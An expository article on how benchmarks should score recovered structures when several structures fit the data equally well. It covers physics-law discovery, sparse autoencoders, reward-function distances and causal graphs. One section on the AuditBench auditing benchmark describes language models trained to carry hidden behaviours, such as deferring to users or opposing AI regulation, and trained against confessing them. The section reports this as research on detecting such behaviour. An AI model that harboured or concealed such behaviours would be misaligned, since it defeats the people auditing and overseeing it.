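# What ground-truth benchmarks can score when several hidden structures fit the data equally well

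## What makes a hidden quantity identifiable?

A ground-truth benchmark tests how closely a method recovers a hidden structure that the designer built into artificial data. The structure may be a physical law, a graph of causes and effects, or a set of directions inside a neural network. Researchers use these benchmarks because the true structure of a real system is rarely known. Statisticians call a hidden quantity *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions determine it. A benchmark's scores are a valid measure of recovery only if the data single out the planted structure, or at least narrow it down to a group of structures that the scoring treats as equal. Otherwise, a method can fit the data perfectly and still lose points for finding a different structure.

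*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which this happens. It consists of 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from our own. Over several rounds, a language model places test particles and reads their noisy trajectories. It then submits a program that predicts motion and a short written explanation. The program has to predict the paths of particles the model never saw. A second language model grades the explanation out of ten against a rubric that experts wrote, and a pass requires nine.

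In one published run, the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B concluded that the force in a world named "fractional" falls off as the inverse square of distance. Its program predicted the unseen particles with a mean squared error of 0.0005, low enough to pass, but its explanation scored five out of ten. The grader said the explanation missed the world's "fractional Laplacian", a variant of the operator behind ordinary gravity, and the slower long-range decay that, according to the rubric, this operator produces.

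The two descriptions are the same force. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) audited the benchmark's public worlds and calculated that the simulator's fractional operator, with parameter α, produces a force proportional to 1/r^(3−2α), where r is distance. This world uses α = 0.5, so the force is exactly inverse-square, and no experiment the benchmark permits can distinguish "fractional operator" from "power law". A second world, "circle", has the same flaw. In these two worlds, all 15 model averages with accurate trajectories failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the data settle every graded claim.

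An error in the rubric complicates that comparison. Eleven of the 15 failures come from the fractional world, where the rubric describes a force that decays more slowly than the ordinary two-dimensional law of 1/r, but the simulated force decays faster. A model could therefore lose marks there for two separate reasons. The equivalence itself follows from algebra and does not depend on the counts.

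Every benchmark of this type has a *generator*, a *planted structure*, the data that the method receives, and a score. In the physics case these are the simulator, the force law, the trajectories, and the prediction error together with the grade. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used a simpler example in *Position*. They drew 16 random directions in an eight-dimensional space (the planted structure) and generated 50,000 points, each a weighted sum of three of those directions. A method received only the points. They scored it by matching its directions one-to-one with the planted ones and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs, a measure called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The problem in the fractional world is that the score depends on a distinction that the data do not contain.

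### Identifiability, strictly and up to a class

Write θ for the hidden structure and P_θ for the distribution of data it generates. The textbook definition, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, quote from Casella and Berger's *Statistical Inference*, is that θ is identifiable if different values produce different distributions:

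θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

The definition of identifiability compares whole distributions, so it assumes unlimited data. If θ is not identifiable, several values of θ give the same distribution and form an *equivalence class*, [θ] = {θ′ : P_θ′ = P_θ}.

In a resistor–capacitor circuit from the audit by Shetty and Braga-Neto, the state x obeys dx/dt = (c₀ − x/c₁)/c₂, with three unknown constants. Multiplying c₀ and c₂ by any positive number λ and dividing c₁ by λ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the three constants cannot be determined from a record of x, however long. The ratio c₀/c₂ and the product c₁c₂ can be, because this rescaling does not change them. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a property is identifiable exactly when it is constant across the equivalence class. In the fractional world, the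 exponent 2 meets that condition, but the name of the operator does not.

Strict uniqueness is often more than anyone needs. If a method returns the right 16 directions in a different order, nobody should mind. So let H be a set of transformations. A structure is *identifiable up to H* if any two values that generate the same data differ only by a member of H:

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ′ = h(θ) for some h in H.

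When H contains only the transformation that changes nothing, this definition is the same as the strict one. For a set of directions, H usually contains reorderings and rescalings. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes several grades of identifiability, from reordering with rescaling and shifts to arbitrary nonlinear distortions of each factor separately, and notes that smaller equivalence classes generally need stronger assumptions. A claim that something "is identifiable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which transformations H contains.

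One line of algebra shows how much can remain open. Suppose each data vector x is a mixture of hidden factors z, combined through a matrix A. Then for any invertible matrix R,

x = Az = (AR)(R⁻¹z).

If two factors have values z = (3, 1) and A is the identity matrix, then x = (3, 1). We can describe x as three steps along the direction (1, 0) and one along (0, 1), or as two steps along (1, 0) and one along (1, 1). The same fixed R converts the first description into the second for every data point, so both fit equally well. If a designer planted the first and the score makes no allowance for R, a method that returns the second loses marks for a difference that does not appear in the data.

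Such a class can be shrunk by assuming more about z or by collecting a different kind of evidence. Assuming that the entries of z are independent or mostly zero, for instance, can rule out many choices of R, including rotations in some cases. To illustrate the effect of evidence, Shetty and Braga-Neto built a simulated world in which two bodies carry hidden charges that enter the law only as a product, so charges of (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give identical motion. Showing the method several pairs of bodies reveals how their products compare but still leaves the individual charges undetermined. Identifiability therefore depends on both the question and the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise argues that whether an explanation of a neural network is identifiable depends on the behaviour in question, the data and the permitted explanations as well as on the network.

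### Three reasons for missing the planted answer

A low score can have three causes. The data may not determine the answer, they may determine it in principle but be too few or too noisy, or they may be sufficient but the algorithm may fail to find the answer. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) distinguishes the first two as problems of identification and estimation. Identification concerns whether two parameter values can produce the same distribution, while estimation concerns how accurately a finite sample recovers a value that the distribution fixes. With unlimited data of the same kind and a perfect algorithm, only non-identifiability would remain.

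How much non-identifiability costs follows from a short argument, which *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) gives as a theorem. Suppose two hidden structures generate the same evidence but have different correct answers. Any method receives the same evidence in both cases, so it gives the first answer with the same probability, p, in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − p when the first structure is the true one, and with probability at least p when the second is. The larger of these numbers is never below one half. A bigger model or a longer dataset changes nothing here, because neither enters the argument. (The bound concerns the worse of the two cases. What a benchmark should expect on average is a question about *score ceilings*, the best expected scores that any method can reach.)

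The physics benchmark also contains the other two failures. In one world, the agent has to estimate the size of an extra spatial dimension. Shetty and Braga-Neto report that the standard error under the benchmark's default experiment is 1.19 after sixteen rounds, against a tolerance of 0.30, while a better-chosen experiment reduces it to 0.026. The default data are too weak, but because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, about sixteen times as much data would bring the error down to the tolerance.

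The failure in the "dark matter" world is algorithmic. The default experiment already separates the number of hidden particles from the strength of their pull, but no model averaged more than 0.56 out of 1 on the explanation. Wiemann and colleagues also show two runs of Claude Opus 4.7, differing only in random seed, in a world where the force periodically reverses. One run tried long measurement times and found the oscillation within four rounds. The other settled early on a constant 1/r force and kept measuring at ever shorter times, where the oscillation does not show. In an interactive benchmark, a poor algorithm can therefore also cause poor data.

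For models with continuous parameters, we can tell some of these cases apart in advance. Shetty and Braga-Neto compute a *sensitivity matrix*, whose entries record how much each prediction changes when one parameter changes slightly. If some combination of small parameter changes leaves every prediction unchanged, the matrix loses rank, and the data cannot determine that combination. If the matrix barely has full rank, the parameters are determined in principle but hard to recover from noisy data.

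They applied the method to 62 systems from ODEBench, a collection of differential equations for testing equation discovery. A single short trajectory was enough to determine the constants of 60 systems. A model of harvesting needed a trajectory from another starting point, and the constants of a resistor–capacitor circuit remained ambiguous from every starting point. Low scores therefore can't generally be blamed on non-identifiability, at least when the form of the equation is given and only its constants are missing.

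The check examines only small changes around one setting, so it can miss a second solution farther away. It also does not carry over directly to graphs and circuits, because these differ by whole arrows and components.

### The structures in question

In a *causal graph*, variables are joined by arrows, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. Causal discovery is the attempt to recover the graph from data. According to *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025), researchers usually evaluate it by simulating data and measuring the distance between the true graph and the estimated one.

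The causal direction between two variables can be ambiguous because any joint distribution can be written as P(x)P(y|x), which matches X → Y, or as P(y)P(x|y), which matches Y → X. *FoundCause* (2026) left several well-known methods out of its comparison on real cause–effect pairs because they return only the class containing both graphs. The remaining methods use further signals, such as nonlinearity or the shape of the noise, to choose a direction.

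The other structures belong to neural networks. When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its *activations*. One can treat the list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Anyone with access to the network can read these values exactly, so the uncertainty is about how best to describe them.

A single neuron in a model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for *features* instead of describing the model's activations neuron by neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the related behaviour. It cautions that a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests need not be the only representation of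 refusal, or a complete one.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network used to find candidate features. It approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned list, x ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, with most of the weights fᵢ equal to zero. The directions aᵢ make up the *dictionary*, and the weights make up the *code*. Training balances accurate reconstruction against a sparse code. This is x = Az again with a sparsity requirement added, usually with more directions than the space has dimensions.

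A *circuit* is a subgraph of a network's computation that researchers propose as responsible for some behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the connections that carry information between them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the statistical notion of identifiability to such explanations by asking whether only one meets a fixed standard of validity. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, they found many different circuits that reproduce the behaviour without error.

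### Agreement between runs, and correctness

Nobody planted the features of an ordinary trained network, so a method's results can't be scored against known answers. Researchers can instead run the same method twice and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues distinguish what this comparison can test from what a ground-truth benchmark tests.

Their setting is a model that learns a *representation*, a function f_θ from inputs to internal vectors. Let S be the set of all parameter settings θ that achieve the lowest expected loss. The representation is *statistically identifiable* up to H if any two settings θ and θ′ in S give the same representation apart from some transformation h in H:

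f_θ = h ∘ f_θ′.

It is *structurally identifiable* up to H if, for every setting in S, some h in H turns the representation into u, the hidden variables that actually generated the data:

h ∘ f_θ = u.

Both definitions also come in a tolerant version, in which the two sides may differ by up to a small error ε. In the paper's own gloss, statistical identifiability makes representations consistent, and structural identifiability makes them consistently "correct". (Engineers and systems biologists use "structural identifiability" for something else, namely whether perfect, noise-free data would fix a model's parameters.)

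Because the variable u appears only in the second definition, agreement can be tested without ground truth. One trains two models, searches H for the transformation that best aligns them, and measures the remaining mismatch. Nelson and colleagues did this for two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average mismatch, as a share of the width of the representation space, was 0.219 when they allowed only a reordering of coordinates, 0.150 when they allowed rotation and overall scaling, and 0.131 when they allowed any linear map. How well two runs agree therefore depends on H, just as identifiability does.

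*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports a sharper case from a synthetic test of SAEs. Runs reliably recovered the subspace spanned by certain planted features, but the individual directions differed from seed to seed.

If two runs differ by more than H allows, they cannot both match the truth up to H. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 dictionary entries and were trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A single run therefore cannot be treated as the definitive list of the network's features. This result alone does not prove that the best solution is ambiguous, because the definition of identifiability concerns settings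 that reach the lowest loss, and real training may stop short of it.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that a method has recovered the true quantity u. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two representations that each map onto u also map onto each other. The converse is false, which Nelson and colleagues illustrate with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. Suppose, for instance, that the true relation is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given enough data, every least-squares fit returns the line y = x − 1/6, so the runs agree even though the true relation is not a line. The method finds the closest approximation its assumptions allow, and repeating it cannot reveal that the assumption of a straight line is wrong.

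Agreement between runs can still be good evidence where the assumptions hold. In the 16-direction test by Song and colleagues, an SAE that keeps only the k largest weights in each code recovered the planted dictionary with an MCC of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard design. The MCC between runs rose along with the MCC against the truth and ended at a similar value. But Song and colleagues had given the successful SAE the right dictionary size and number of active directions. On activations from a real language model, where neither number is known, the same design reached an agreement of about 0.80 between runs.

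## How can a benchmark score an answer when several fit equally well?

When several structures fit the data equally well, even a perfect method will sometimes return the wrong one. We therefore need to know what a perfect method would score before we can judge a low score.

### The score ceiling

Suppose a benchmark's generator draws a structure θ with probability π(θ) and produces a dataset D from it. A method sees D and returns an answer a, which earns the score s(a, θ). Bayes' rule combines π with the data to give p(θ | D), the probability of each structure that is still possible. The expected score of answer a is then the sum of p(θ | D) s(a, θ) over all structures. The best possible method chooses the answer with the highest expected score for each dataset, and the ceiling C is the average of those highest values over datasets:

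C = E_D [ max_a Σ_θ p(θ | D) s(a, θ) ].

Choosing at random among answers doesn't help, because an average of several expected scores is never larger than the largest of them.

With unlimited data, only the members of one equivalence class remain possible. If the class has K equally probable members, and the score is 1 for the planted structure and 0 for anything else, then choosing any member gives the highest possible expected score, 1/K. When the class always has two such members, the best possible expected score is 50%.

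Classes can differ in size from one dataset to the next. Suppose the generator chooses uniformly among N structures that fall into M classes. A class of size K comes up with probability K/N and allows an average score of 1/K, so every class adds 1/N to the overall average. The highest possible average is therefore M/N. If three of four structures are equivalent, there are two classes and the highest possible average is 2/4.

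An uneven prior raises the highest expected score above 1/K. If the generator plants one member of a pair 90% of the time, a method that always returns that member scores 0.9 on average, even though the data still don't distinguish the two. A score above 1/K can therefore come from knowing which structures the generator plants most often, which would be of no use on real data.

If the benchmark gives partial credit, the answer with the highest expected score may not fit the data. Suppose the hidden value θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an answer a scores 1 − (a − θ)²/4. Answering +1 or −1 gives an expected score of 0.5, but answering 0, which is certainly wrong, scores 0.75.

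Deng (2026), in *When Identical Rows Disagree*, calculated a ceiling on performance for OddBench, a collection of 690 datasets for detecting anomalies, or unusual rows in a table. In 147 of these datasets, some identical rows are labeled "anomaly" in one place and "normal" in another. A deterministic detector must give identical rows the same score, so it cannot separate them. The benchmark's measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal row, with half credit for ties.

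Deng proves that the best detector ranks each group of identical rows by its share of anomalies. Let group a contain p_a anomalies and n_a normal rows, and group b contain p_b and n_b. Ranking a above b places an anomaly above a normal row in p_a × n_b pairs, and ranking b above a does so in p_b × n_a pairs. The first product is at least as large whenever a has the higher share of anomalies, so swapping neighbouring groups that are out of order never lowers the score. Suppose three anomalies and one normal row are identical, and the test set contains six other normal rows. The best detector ranks the anomaly above the normal row in 18 of the 21 pairs and ties them in the other three. Counting each tie as half, the maximum score is 19.5/21, or about 0.93.

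On the real datasets the ceiling was usually close to 1. It fell below 0.99 in 29 datasets, below 0.95 in 17 and below 0.90 in seven. Deng computes it from the test labels, so it is the best score attainable with hindsight. The ceiling C defined above is equal or lower, because it applies to a method that must answer before seeing those labels.

### Five scoring rules

The ceiling depends on the scoring rule as well as on the data, so a designer can raise it by changing what counts as correct. In the earlier example of two bodies with hidden charges, only the product of the charges affects the motion. Suppose the designer plants the charges (2, 0.5) and a method returns (1, 1).

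If a benchmark's rule is to match the planted structure, it marks a different structure wrong even when that structure fits the data equally well. This rule works well when only one structure fits. When several fit, part of the score measures how well a method guesses the designer's choice. The explanation grade in the DiscoverPhysics benchmark has this defect in the two worlds where the rubric demands a "fractional operator". Shetty and Braga-Neto report that the best model averaged 0.48 out of 1 in one of these worlds and 0.70 in the other, while the best models in three other worlds reached 1.00. However, the "dark matter" world showed that a low top score doesn't prove an answer is ambiguous. Shetty and Braga-Neto therefore recommend checking every rubric claim for identifiability before releasing a benchmark.

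A designer can instead convert both answers to a *canonical representative*, the one member of each class that a fixed rule selects, and compare the results. If the rule is to make the two charges equal, (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) both become (1, 1), and the method gets full marks. For causal graphs, the usual representative is a partly directed graph called a CPDAG. Comparing representatives rewards finding the right class, but the designer has to know exactly which structures belong to the same class. The size of an error can also depend on the choice of representative. Suppose one method estimates a product of 1 when the truth is 4, and another estimates 81 when the truth is 100. With equal charges, the designer compares (1, 1) with (2, 2) for the first method and (9, 9) with (10, 10) for the second, so both errors have a length of about 1.4. If the rule sets the first charge to 1, the errors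 are 3 and 19.

Another approach is to search the allowed transformations for the one that brings the answer closest to the planted structure, and to score the remaining distance. Multiplying the first charge by 2 and dividing the second by 2 turns (1, 1) into (2, 0.5), so the distance between those pairs is zero. The mean correlation coefficient works this way, pairing recovered directions with planted ones before comparing them. The method fails if it allows too many transformations. If the search may transform both structures, even charges with different products become indistinguishable. Pairs with products 4 and 1 can become (1000, 0.004) and (1000, 0.001), and larger first charges bring them as close as we like. The search can also be slow, or stop before it finds the best alignment.

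The fourth option is to score only consequences that the whole class shares. In the example, the benchmark would score the force between the bodies, not the individual charges. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same idea to AI systems. It examines what actions a system might take given all the models of the world compatible with its behaviour, without trying to identify the true one. This rule rewards conclusions that the data support, but a method can get the tested consequences right for the wrong reasons. For example, a program that interpolates between recorded paths may predict motion well under familiar conditions without containing any law of force.

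Finally, the benchmark can ask for a set of answers and score how many of the structures that fit the data are in the set and how many of its answers don't fit. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests language models this way. In one task, the model receives a list of which nodes in a hidden causal graph respond when each node is perturbed. Every descendant of the perturbed node responds, so the chain A → B → C gives the same results with or without an extra arrow from A to C. Chen and colleagues enumerated all the graphs that fit the observations and usually asked for as many answers as there were valid graphs. They measured *validity* (the share of answers that fit), *uniqueness* (the share that don't repeat an earlier answer) and *recovery* (the share of the valid graphs that the model found).

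With 160 valid graphs, every answer from three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, fitted the observations. But GPT-5 found only 71.2% of the graphs, Gemini 72.4% and Grok 57.7%. A benchmark that accepted any single valid graph would have given all three full marks. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to models repeating a few favoured answers. But chance also produces repeats, and 160 uniform random draws with replacement would find only about 63% of the graphs on average.

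A benchmark that scores sets of graphs needs to penalize larger sets, or a method could achieve perfect coverage by listing every conceivable graph. One possible rule gives a set 1 divided by its size if it contains the planted structure, and 0 otherwise. If the class has K equally probable members, a set of m of them contains the planted one with probability m/K and then earns 1/m, so its expected score is 1/K for every m. Submitting the whole class therefore scores no better on average than guessing one member. Dividing the size of the overlap between the submitted set and the true class by the size of their union solves this, because the complete class then scores 1 and a single member scores 1/K.

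The designer must also decide which answers count as duplicates. In a task on Boolean formulas, Chen and colleagues merge "x and y" with "y and x", but they don't merge all formulas that have the same truth table. For example, they count "x" and "x or (x and y)" as separate hypotheses, although both are true exactly when x is true. When infinitely many answers fit, as with the two charges, a method can't list them all, so it has to submit a description such as "any two charges whose product is 1".

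### Rewards that recommend the same behaviour

Reward functions are a good test of these rules because theorists have worked out exactly which ones are equivalent. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between *states* by taking *actions*, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy maximises the expected total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1.

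*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem, credited to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021), that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the states. The same ambiguity affects attempts to find out what a language model's training rewarded. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function from a model trained on human feedback and acknowledges that several reward functions can lead to the same policy.

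The transformation behind this ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. The original reward is 1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

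| Step | Original reward R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B to B | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The best policy under both rewards is to go to A and stay there. Under the shaped reward, moving from A to B gives 9, while staying in A gives only 1. But an agent that stays in B then loses 1 on every step, and those losses, discounted back to the time of the move, total −9. Moving to B and staying there is worth 0, while staying in A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that starts in B gets −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1 by moving to A and −10 by staying.

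This works for any potential Φ because the added terms cancel along a path. Each step adds γΦ(s′) for the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount, after discounting. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That term is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which one is best. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either.

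Comparing rewards number by number is therefore a poor way to score them. In the table, two equivalent rewards differ by as much as 10. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that rewards with nearly identical numbers can also have opposite effects. If ε is a tiny positive number, the rewards εR and −εR are almost equal but rank all policies in opposite orders.

### EPIC and STARC

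In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that ignores potential shaping and positive scaling. It compares a canonical representative of each one.

The first step removes the shaping. It replaces R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

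where S and S′ are states and A an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′), but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. A similar cancellation takes care of s′, and the last term removes any constant.

In the two-state example with uniform distributions, the average reward is 0.5 for transitions that start in A, 0 for those that start in B, and 0.25 overall. The canonical reward for staying in A is then 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.725. In the order of the table, the four canonical values are 0.725, −0.725, 0.225 and −0.225. The shaped reward averages 5 for transitions that start in A and −5.5 for those that start in B, but the formula gives the same four canonical values.

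The second step is to sample state–action–state transitions from a *coverage distribution* and compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the rewards match up to scale and 1 when they are exact opposites. Because positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, any two rewards in the same equivalence class are at distance zero from each other.

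Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for R_B when the true reward is R_A. The value it loses, its *regret*, is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that K times the coverage probability of each transition is at least the probability that either best policy makes that transition at any given time. The bound holds even for environments that the method never saw, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter there.

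The EPIC distance between two rewards can depend heavily on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the true reward except near one false goal, which it rewards more than the real one. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 when they sampled transitions from an expert's runs, which never go near the false goal, and 0.397 when they used a mixture of expert and random movement. The larger distance better predicted the results of training, since policies trained on Mirage earned an average of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

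The same paper also tried taking the smallest distance over allowed transformations. If both rewards can shrink, the distance between any two can get arbitrarily close to zero, as with the two charges. Gleave and colleagues avoided this by transforming only one reward and normalising the result, but they still had to approximate the minimum by gradient descent. In one task, they estimated the distance between two equivalent rewards as 0.58 when it should have been 0. The comparisons for that task took 31 hours, compared with less than two for EPIC.

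STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues introduced, has a larger equivalence class. They note that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. For example, if an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, the ranking of policies is the same whether the rewards for X and Y are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.

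A STARC distance first maps each reward to a representative that is free of shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to fix any policy, calculate V(s), the expected future reward from state s under that policy, and replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that the action can produce. In the two-state example, with a policy that stays or moves at random, V(A) is 2.75 and V(B) is 2.25, and the four values match EPIC's. The STARC distance then divides each representative by its size, unless it is zero, to remove the scale, and finally measures the ordinary distance between the results.

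For finite environments, Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance d(R₁, R₂) is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also bound the loss, measured by R₁, from switching from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. This loss is at most a constant times d(R₁, R₂) times the gap between the best and worst achievable values under R₁, and for some pair of policies it is at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

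EPIC doesn't have this guarantee. Its bound contains the overall size of the reward, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies achieve nearly the same value. EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies in the same order. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norms.

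Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on the environment's transition probabilities, and in large environments researchers have to estimate the STARC distance from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the true value is 0. This was still lower than the estimates for three non-equivalent pairs, which ranged from 1.26 to 1.71. A benchmark could therefore use such estimates to rank methods, but a pass mark near zero would reject correct answers.

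### The right class depends on the use

Researchers have often evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and checking the policy's behaviour. Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so this test can miss important differences between them. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but a method learns the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A either way. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent with the learned reward goes to C, the user's least favourite.

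Such errors are easy to make when the observed agent always acts optimally, because it never reveals what it would choose second. Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out the ambiguity for three standard models of behaviour in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An optimal agent's choices generally don't determine how its reward ranks all policies. If the agent makes mistakes in a known way, choosing better actions more often than worse ones, its choices determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the model of behaviour is correct and the environment stays the same.

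The ambiguity is no longer harmless if the environment changes. Suppose a risky action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and a safe action always pays 1. One reward function gives 101 for X and −99 for Y, and another gives −99 for X and 101 for Y. The risky action is worth 1 on average under both, so no behaviour in this environment distinguishes them. If the probability of X rises to 51%, the risky action is worth 3 on average under the first function and −1 under the second, so the risky action is better under the first and the safe action is better under the second.

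Because redistribution permits payoffs of any size, even a slight change in the probabilities can have this effect. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in transition probabilities, some previously equivalent rewards are at the maximum possible STARC distance. They prove the same for changes in the discount factor, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. In the two-state example, if γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the original reward still favours staying in A. Under the shaped reward, however, staying in A is now worth 2, while moving to B and remaining there is worth 9 − 1 = 8.

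A designer therefore has to decide what the recovered reward is for. If the aim is to rank policies in the training environment, STARC's class is the right one, and a shaped copy of the true reward works just as well as the original. If the aim is to predict behaviour in new environments, differences within that class matter, but data from one environment cannot show which reward in the class is correct. Stricter scoring would then lower the highest mark a method could reach without making any method more informative. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues that reduces the ambiguity by combining observations from several environments.

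### Planted behaviours in language models

The same question arises in auditing benchmarks, where answers are in ordinary language and no one has a formula for the equivalence class. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigates each model and submits up to ten predictions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares these with the true description and counts the audit as a success if any prediction "strongly implies the true quirk" and captures the core behavioural pattern.

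The published instructions tell the judge to reject vague answers but give no rule for scoring a different description that predicts the same behaviour. Suppose the planted behaviour is deference to users and the agent reports that the model seeks their approval. The two descriptions might predict the same replies in every conversation the agent tried, and the judge would have to decide without guidance whether one implies the other. Allowing ten predictions helps. If K descriptions are equally probable and only one counts, the agent's best chance of naming it rises from 1/K with one guess to 10/K with ten distinct guesses, or to 1 if K is ten or less. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the auditor must name the single most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak.

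The results still limit how many failures ambiguity can explain, because the highest achievable score cannot be lower than the expected score of an actual method. One group of AuditBench models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and then had the lighter of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, an agent with only ordinary chat tools succeeded in 40.2% of runs, and one with a tool that generates many varied text prompts for the model to continue succeeded in 86.6%. Most of the chat-only agent's failures therefore came from missing evidence that a better tool could collect, not from planted behaviours that no investigation could tell apart.

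## How should recovered causal graphs be scored?

As with reward functions, theorists have worked out exactly which causal graphs fit the same data. But the most common score for a recovered graph counts differences that no method can detect from the data. Suppose that rainfall (X) raises the level of a river (Y), and the river floods a road (Z). The planted structure is X → Y → Z. A method receives *observational* data, meaning records of the three variables with no outside interference.

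### Which graphs fit the same data

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once we know the third, neither helps us predict the other. Rainfall (X) and flooding (Z) are correlated, but once we know the river level (Y), rainfall no longer helps us predict flooding, so X and Z are independent given Y.

The planted graph, X → Y → Z, allows any distribution of the form P(x)P(y|x)P(z|y). Two other graphs allow the same distributions. As in the two-variable case, we can rewrite P(x)P(y|x) as P(y)P(x|y), which gives the fork X ← Y → Z. Rewriting P(y)P(z|y) as P(z)P(y|z) then gives the reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z. Without further assumptions, no amount of observational data can distinguish these three graphs.

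In the graph X → Y ← Z, by contrast, X and Z are independent but become dependent once we know Y. Y is called a *collider*, a variable at which two arrows meet. For example, let X and Z be two coin flips and Y the number of heads. The flips are independent, but if we know there was exactly one head, we can infer from X being heads that Z is tails.

In larger graphs, we have to check every path between two variables. A set of known variables *blocks* a path if it contains a non-collider on that path. The set also blocks the path if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything the collider influences, directly or indirectly. If the set blocks every path, it *separates* the two variables, and they are independent given the set.

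Wahl and Runge (2024), in *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs*, call two graphs *Markov equivalent* if they have the same separations. We can check this without listing the separations, because Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two directed graphs without cycles are equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies (pairs of variables joined by an edge) and the same *unshielded* colliders. A collider is unshielded if the two variables pointing into it are not adjacent. If they are adjacent, no set of variables separates them, so we can't detect the collider from an independence between them. All six ways of directing a triangle without a cycle are therefore equivalent.

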